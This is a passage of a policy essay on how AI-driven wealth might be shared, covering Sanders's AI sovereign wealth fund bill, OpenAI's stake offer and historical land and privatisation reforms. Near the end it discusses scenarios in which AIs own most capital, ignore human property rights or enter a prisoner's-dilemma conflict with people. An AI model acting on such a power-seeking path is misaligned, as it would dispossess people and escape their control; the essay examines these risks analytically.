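The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that this covers Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, which could not then share a director with the rest of the company or lend money to it. Axios doubts that AI business could be kept separate from other business, and compares the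 attempt to separating online from offline business in 1998.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones to give the fund a 50 percent stake. Someone with 10 shares would still have 10, but their stake would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the company later gave employees 10 new shares, it would owe the fund another 10.

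The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives on each board as those votes allowed. Half the votes would probably give the fund more power than the "equal representation" and ability to block harmful decisions that Sanders describes. At most American companies, the candidates with the most votes become directors, so the fund could fill every seat unless all the other shareholders voted for the same rival candidates.

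The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent of that a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Because the fund's shares would receive the same dividend as everyone else's, the companies would also have to pay private shareholders $350 billion. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent, which is closer to what large American companies pay, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

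The fund might also sell shares. The bill forbids only payouts that would require a sale, though Roll Call and Axios both report that the fund could not sell shares. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed such a tax before Sanders did, expect the fund to sell some shares regularly. They think it could do so without weakening its influence over the companies, but this seems optimistic, because if it sold 4 percent of its holdings every year to make up the difference, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent in ten years.

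Nobody would have a legal right to the $1,000. Congress would have to approve the money each year, and could spend it on health care, housing or schools instead. The payment would also be small compared with the wages workers might lose to AI. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, so $350 billion would replace about 3 percent of their pay.

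### Smaller transfers, and one plan with none

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) called for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. In July the Financial Times reported the 5 percent offer. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary. Altman wanted all the leading American AI developers to give the same share, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

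A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. That is about $125 per American, and paying out 5 percent of it each year would give each person about $6. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent, the fund would hold $700 billion and the yearly payout would be about $100 per person.

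President Donald Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing companies or capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He also mentioned universal capital accounts.

Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief in South Korea's presidential office, proposed a "citizen dividend" in a social media post as the market values of the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix rose towards a trillion dollars. The dividend would share out the excess profits of AI, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It would raise incomes but leave the chipmakers' shares with their present owners, so it is not a property reset.

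In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules and let people all over the world invest in them. The plan involves no transfer, and owners would have little reason to resist because new investors would pay for their shares. It would also admit foreigners, whom the American plans leave out. But like the tenant in the Coasean argument, people without savings could not buy in unless a government or pension fund did it for them.

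### How much control each plan gives citizens

Trammell and Ho arrange the main ideas for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control over capital each gives citizens. This table uses their five steps, but the matching with current plans is not theirs.

| Step | What citizens control | Closest current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, because owners decide whether to give | None |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | South Korea's citizen dividend |
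| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, but the state also votes as a shareholder | Sanders's bill; OpenAI's fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, possibly with voting rights | Altman's 5 percent, if it went into personal accounts |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can redirect, shut down or destroy | None |

One advantage that Trammell and Ho see in the plans lower down the table is that a company that moves abroad may escape a tax but still owes its shareholders dividends. Another is that the plans could give people bargaining power when their labour is no longer needed. Workers have been able to win votes and welfare partly because they could strike, and people who could switch off machines would have a similar threat. Trammell and Ho concede that people may not need this threat, since rich countries already support many people who do not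 work, especially the elderly.

They also note that a fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than owning shares themselves would. The Czech experience supports this, because millions of small investors there had almost no say in what the fund managers did.

### Personal shares or a pooled fund

Unless a writer is named, the comparisons below with land reform, vouchers and other resets are inferences from the earlier history, not arguments made by the plans' supporters or critics.

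If Altman's 5 percent reached citizens as shares they could sell, many would probably sell them early, as Russians did with their vouchers. A holding of $125 is too small for most people to spend time on. Taiwan restricted resale for up to ten years, and resale of these shares may be restricted too. Axios reports that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025 and that generally stay locked until the child turns 18. Giving everyone the same small piece of every company, much as Poland did, would also spare people from having to value AI companies.

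A pooled fund prevents people from selling their stakes early, but a new government can abolish it, as Sweden's did in the 1990s. Swedish workers lacked a personal reason to defend their fund. A yearly payment would give people that reason, and Alaska's fund, which makes one, has lasted 50 years. But the payment can still shrink. According to Sanders's bill, it fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

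### What the state would do with its votes

Sanders wants voting shares so that the public can stop decisions that would cause mass job losses. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, likewise defend government stakes in companies for their "civic dividends", which they think critics overlook. The critics worry about two nearly opposite dangers.

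David Sacks, an investor who formerly led AI policy at the White House, fears state control of AI and warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of government and business. He thought direct ownership could help the government build a system of surveillance and social credit that reached into everything.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, worry more that AI companies would control the state. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) If the fund owned half of Nvidia, its managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips, just as private investors do. The government might then weaken regulations, suppress competition or push people to use AI where it doesn't belong. Non-voting shares would partly answer Sacks, but they wouldn't help with this problem, because the state would still profit when the share price rose. The state would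 also have no vote to use against the company's management.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, whose oil fund holds large stakes in oil companies. They argue that these stakes have not made the companies greener, and that the government's dependence on the companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway also earns a great deal from its own oilfields through taxes and direct state ownership, so it would be reluctant to close them even if the fund owned no oil shares.

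Their alternative is to tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and to build public AI models that private ones would have to match. Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, which they praise for its transparency but admit is weaker than the best commercial models. An energy tax would partly share the fund's drawback, because it too would raise more money as the industry grew, but it would keep the government off the companies' boards.

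Under Sanders's bill, the fund's representatives on each board could put worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The American Action Forum objects to this. Czech fund managers also had no clear legal duty to the people whose money they managed, and many used that freedom to enrich themselves. The bill's directors would have public goals, but these are so broad that a director who steered a contract to a friend's firm could claim to be protecting jobs.

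As its main safeguard, the bill would make the commission publish its shareholder votes every quarter and a report on its directors' actions every year, though the report could leave out confidential company information. The bill also forbids the commission to coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors at every company have the same instructions. Sweden's 1983 law had a simpler safeguard, capping each fund at 8 percent of a company's votes.

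### Private bargains and public threats

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, writing for the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, prefer a compulsory transfer because they distrust private bargains. They expect that under a voluntary approach the government would make a separate deal with each company, probably for non-voting shares, and companies would get government favours the public might never learn about. A later administration could also cancel such a deal without asking anyone. Prospect's article similarly suggests that Altman may see 5 percent as a small concession that would help protect against regulation.

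The offer became public days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware, so it's understandable to suspect that OpenAI made it to get out of trouble with the government. The timing doesn't prove this, and Altman had already suggested government stakes to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to a source cited in the Wallstreetcn report.

The "voluntary" donations that Russian oligarchs made to renovate a palace are an uncomfortable parallel, because they bought the donors no legal protection. Ireland is a better model, because a public act of Parliament set the terms on which landlords sold after 1903. The threat of compulsion helped persuade the landlords to sell. Sanders's bill could have a similar effect even if it never passes, since a company that fears losing half its stock may gladly give up 5 or 10 percent instead.

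The threat is more credible if voters support it. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Sweden's wage-earner funds never had majority support. But survey answers may change once opponents have paid for a campaign, and Sanders complains that the AI companies can spend heavily against politicians they dislike.

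Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope that some companies might accept a compulsory tax to get predictable rules. They mention that the government forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline at short notice. A company might give up a few percent of its stock to avoid such incidents, but it seems unlikely to give up half.

### Taking shares without paying for them

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Sanders's fund, unlike Norway's and Alaska's, would not draw on resources the government already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in effect that AI is a public resource too, arguing that companies trained their models on the work of writers, scientists and ordinary people without permission or payment, so the public is only reclaiming what it owns.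 Even if he is right, this doesn't show that the public is owed exactly half of each company, or that a maker of robots or data centre equipment owes the same share as a company that trains models.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. The case helps to show that a tax need not be in cash. It is weaker evidence on whether a court would accept the transfer of half a company as a tax, rather than treat it as a taking of property for which the owner must be compensated.

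West Germany's *Lastenausgleich* also had a headline rate of 50 percent, but owners had until 1979 to pay and kept control of their firms. Sanders's fund would take its half at once, and the owners would lose control. It would avoid the Germans' main worry about a faster levy, which was that companies would have to find the cash. Since the owners are politically strong and the bill offers them nothing, its prospects look more like those of Meidner's plan in Sweden than those of Japan's land reform.

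The $200 million threshold also differs from a retention limit, which takes only the excess. A Korean farmer with four hectares had to give up one and kept three. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would owe half its stock, including value it had built up below the threshold. Owners of growing companies would have a strong reason to keep AI sales just below the threshold or to sell to a foreign buyer. The bill has rules against moving offshore and splitting into smaller related companies, but none that make the charge rise gradually. Taxing only the part of a company's value above a set amount would do that.

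Axios objects that the tax would hurt ordinary people whose pension funds own AI shares. Hundreds of thousands of small landlords in Japan had the same complaint. Under the AI tax, the payout could make up for much of the harm. Someone with $10,000 in these shares would lose about $5,000, and would get it back in five years if the fund paid $1,000 a year, or in 25 years if it paid $200. More ordinary people will own AI shares as OpenAI and Anthropic sell them to the public, so a transfer after the stock market listings would meet more opposition from small investors than one before.

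### Who would run the fund

The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One commissioner would represent labour, and others would need experience in fields such as AI, privacy or managing pension funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. Citizens would not elect any of the commissioners, whereas Japanese farmers elected most of their village land commissioners.

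The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. A commissioner could not own shares in the AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. These rules address the kind of capture that spoiled the Czech auctions, where officials had inside information to sell. They would do less to stop a president from choosing loyal commissioners.

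The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which is supposed to be independent of the White House. But the Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms that end two years apart, while the commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger. If the first seven took office together, a single president could replace all of them five years later.

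## Where does the comparison with AGI fail?

Most differences between AGI and the past resets make the starting allocation matter more, but they also make some historical methods harder to copy.

### Companies can move

Japanese landlords could not move their rice fields abroad to escape land reform, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country, and its shareholders can move there too. Trammell expects capital to become more mobile once machines do all the work, partly because a factory run by robots needs no skilled workers nearby.

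West German manufacturers had until 1979 to pay the *Lastenausgleich*, and the government could count on their factories still being there. A government that collected so slowly after AGI might have little left to tax, because if returns are much higher, investors could shift their capital abroad quickly by reinvesting there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so he puts all his new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, he will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade. If it earns 100 percent, this will take at most a year. The government could tax land, which can't be moved, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income.

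This strengthens the case for taking shares early, because a company that moves abroad still owes its shareholders dividends, as Trammell and Ho note. But Czech fund managers left shareholders with firms stripped of their assets, and an AI company's managers could do the same by licensing its models cheaply to a new company abroad.

*Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats capital flight as a smaller problem, because powerful states can restrict the movement of capital and force weaker states to cooperate if their leaders want to. Russia in the 1990s is a warning, since the state did little to stop owners from moving their money abroad. Mowshowitz also thinks the technology industry is mostly bluffing when it threatens to leave California, except when the threat is over wealth taxes.

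### Nobody knows what the assets are worth

Taiwan's government could price a field at two and a half harvests because officials knew roughly what it yielded. An AI company is harder to price because most of its value lies in profits it may earn years from now. If a company has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise fail, a fair price today is about $1 trillion. A government that pays this will probably lose its $1 trillion, but if the company succeeds, the old owners will have missed out on $9 trillion. Either result would look like a scandal afterwards. Russia had a similar problem with Gazprom, whose value later soared, so this difference is one of degree.

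A government that takes shares does not have to guess the price. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe public stakes as a kind of insurance. If AI stalls, the stakes earn a modest return, and if it transforms the economy, they earn more just as wage tax revenue falls. But the old owners will still want to know what they will get in exchange. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a one-time levy on existing capital. In theory it is better than a continuing tax, because owners who don't expect it cannot avoid it by investing less. But they consider it impractical, since owners would fear expropriation and a government cannot easily commit to never repeating the levy.

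It is also hard to know which assets will matter. Astral Codex Ten points out that the computing revolution did not make IBM's shareholders rich, nor did the internet enrich Yahoo's. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) adds that fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete. Suppose an investor buys a $100,000 robot and wants a 5 percent return. If the robot loses a tenth of its value in a year, it has to earn $15,000 that year. If a better model halves its value, it has to earn $55,000, of which $50,000 only replaces the lost value.

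Economic Forces concludes that capital might stop accumulating well before wages become negligible. Labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines can replace people in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than wages forever. Otherwise, people could still save from their wages, and the effect of the first allocation would gradually fade.

Past resets often gave people the particular asset they worked with. A field in Japan could still be farmed 30 years later, whereas shares in one AI company might be worthless in five. A claim on the whole economy would last longer, so it matters a good deal how such claims are first divided, and less how shares in today's leading companies are.

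### People may have nothing to withhold

Irish tenants helped win land reform by refusing to pay rent, and Japanese tenants who received land later voted for parties that would protect it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AGI would remove much of this leverage. In its account, governments build schools and keep courts honest partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and partly because citizens can threaten a ruler's hold on power. A government funded by oil needs its citizens less, and the same would be true of one funded by taxes on AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, so a steep rise in that share would be an early sign that governments were coming to need their citizens less.

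Drago and Laine think the "intelligence curse" could be worse than the oil curse because AI would not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil-rich dictator needs. A government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind rivals that did not.

But oil money has had very different results in different countries. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the gap to how much each country's elite feared losing power. That is not very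 comforting, since a ruler with a robot army would have less to fear. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil.

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work, above all the elderly. In their account, this could continue even if the recipients had no leverage, because each rich citizen would pay taxes to avoid punishment by a legal system that the other rich citizens fund. They concede that a shock could upset this arrangement. Pensions are also an especially favourable example for their argument, because the elderly vote and most taxpayers expect to grow old.

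British abolition suggests that doing useful work is not enough to secure a share of the wealth. Planters badly wanted the labour of the people freed in 1834, but those people had no vote, and Parliament gave them no money. If votes matter more than labour, people might keep some protection after AGI as long as elections continue. Trammell adds that people can gain power from the ability to cause destruction. His example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him, though such threats would be a poor basis for a welfare state.

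If people lose their leverage as workers, what they own at the start matters more, because they may have no way to demand a share later. The lesson from Ireland and Japan, that ordinary people can help win a reset and then defend it, also becomes less reliable.

### Mistakes may be permanent

In 1952, West Germany's parliament partly repaired the currency reform of 1948. In the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* on capital and ambition, Rudolf Laine gives reasons to doubt that a government could make a similar repair after AGI. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because investors struggle to recognize it, there isn't much of it, and the best people often care more about their work than about pay. AI systems remove these obstacles because anyone who can afford the computers can run copies of the best one. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AIs without finding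 a single human founder.

Laine thinks people without capital would then lose the main routes by which outsiders have displaced those at the top. He also doubts that governments would deliberately level wealth, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes past large reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Irish land purchase is a partial exception, though the landlords received cash for their land. The best outcome Laine expects is something like a much richer and more static Norway, where people trace someone's high position to an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

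The evidence on families strengthens this argument. The descendants of American slaveholders and Chinese landlords recovered partly through skills, upbringing and connections. Trammell expects that once machines do all the work, what parents teach their children will stop affecting incomes. Children's incomes would then depend on how much wealth their parents have and how much they pass on. Today's rich families often lose their position when an heir spends the fortune, but after AGI more of them might use trusts that prevent this. A family that did spend its capital could hardly ever earn it back.

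Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives eight reasons to doubt that people's relative wealth will be fixed after AGI. The best is that voters may change their minds about great fortunes. They tolerate them now partly because economic growth depends on capitalists, but they may be less tolerant of rich people who live forever and do nothing. If taxes held the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy, old fortunes would shrink relative to the economy, and Alexander considers this fairly likely. He also mentions that large families split up fortunes, but he doubts this would matter much, since some of the rich would have few heirs or might never die.

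Alexander later argued in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would be enough to keep people as well off in absolute terms as they are today. The US government already redistributes about 25 percent of income. He also warned that people who lose their jobs early may suffer badly before that growth arrives. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he described rule by oligarchs as a narrow range of possible futures between annihilation and plenty.

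This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, but Laine worries mostly about power. Alexander's answer on power depends on democracy surviving. He suggests asking whether AI companies train their models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. On this view, who controls the models on the first day may matter more than who holds the shares.

Some of the permanence would also depend on the rules people choose. The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes a scenario in which people receive claims to distant galaxies and the rich buy many of them. The rich can do this only because the rules allow people to sell. Taiwan's restrictions on resale are a precedent, but they lasted ten years at most. A permanent ban would be riskier because nobody could undo it if it turned out to be a mistake.

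If Laine is right, the starting allocation matters far more than it did in any past reset, and following the Czech example of acting fast and fixing the rules later would be dangerous.

### Most people live somewhere else

Past resets mostly divided wealth within one country. Even an American fund that worked perfectly would leave out about 96 percent of humanity, including people abroad who lost their jobs to American AI.

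Trammell explains why other countries might not catch up. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and employ underused workers more productively. If machines replace workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it had at the start. Laine adds that governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners. They would also have less reason to admit immigrants, since the main economic reason to admit them is their work.

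Irish land purchase had a smaller version of this problem, since it helped tenants but offered little to labourers who had no farm to buy. In Japan, politicians tried to weaken land reform, but a foreign army forced them to accept it. That advantage may not carry over to AGI, because the countries with the leading AI companies are also among the strongest militarily, and nobody could occupy them and redistribute the companies' shares.

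Poorer countries could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does, but most have little money to do so. Trammell thinks that limiting inequality would take a global tax on capital. A country that refused to join might attract so much investment that it outgrew the rest of the world combined and could ignore other countries' sanctions. He has what he calls a tenuous hope that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their promises. Without such a tax, how wealth is first divided between countries could matter even more than how it is first divided within them.

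### Property rights may not survive

The argument so far assumes that people can keep what they own. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, compares asserting property rights against a superintelligence to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea. If he is right, how shares are first divided hardly matters.

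Guive thinks people's property would be safer if AI systems owned some too. He compares people to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them. Guive thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would then wonder whether they were next. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if human work had become worthless. They could also demand wages, so a company would have to build AIs that wanted to repay the cost of training them. That would give the company a commercial reason to align the AIs' goals with its own.

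The argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, because it would have nobody to reassure. It also fails if AIs can coordinate well enough without property law, or if they agree to respect only one another's property. In January 2026 Guive put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10 percent. He expects AIs to join the human economy gradually. He regards the Tasmanians' encounter with the colonists, who shared no legal system with them and dispossessed them, as the kind of sudden encounter to avoid.

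Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could help keep the peace between people and AIs with conflicting goals. Without it, they argue, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack gives the attacker 5 and the victim nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Both will therefore attack and get 1 instead of 3. If AIs could make enforceable contracts, and future trade added 4 to the value of peace, peace would be worth 7, and neither side would gain by attacking as long as it expected the other to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would achieve this on its own, because it creates no new wealth and people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

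People would still need something to sell after AGI. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could sell their labor, because even an AI that is better at everything might pay people to do some tasks so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones. The argument fails if running another machine costs less than feeding a person.

Another problem, raised in *Dos Capital*, is that AIs that could own capital would probably earn the best returns on it and end up with nearly all of it. Russia's experience also counts against Guive, because oligarchs who could pay for their own protection did little to secure everyone else's property, and powerful AIs might behave the same way. In Taiwan, the people who received land seem to have become wary of upheaval, but they were small farmers who could not have protected their fields alone.

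### Taxing AIs that own everything

Korinek and Lockwood ask how people could live if AIs did end up with all the capital. While people still buy most of what the economy produces, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes. But if AIs spend their income on their own projects, those taxes miss most of the economy. The government then has to tax the AIs' capital directly, and taking more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later.

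Suppose AIs own capital of 100, which grows to 120 in a year after their spending. A 4 percent tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 10 percent tax gives them 12 but leaves only 108. If this continues, the lower tax pays more each year from about the fifteenth year on. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. It does not depend on how fast the AIs' capital grows or on what the AIs want. If people are less willing to put off consumption, the best rate in one example rises to about 11 percent.

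In this model, people own nothing at the start and still live off the AI economy, so the starting allocation of property matters less than the power to tax. This weakens the lesson from East Asia that a government has to change who owns property. But the AIs in the model never move their capital abroad or resist the tax. If the government had a 10 percent chance each year of permanently losing the power to tax, the best rate under the simple formula would rise from 4 to about 14 percent, because a government that may be unable to collect later should take more while it can.
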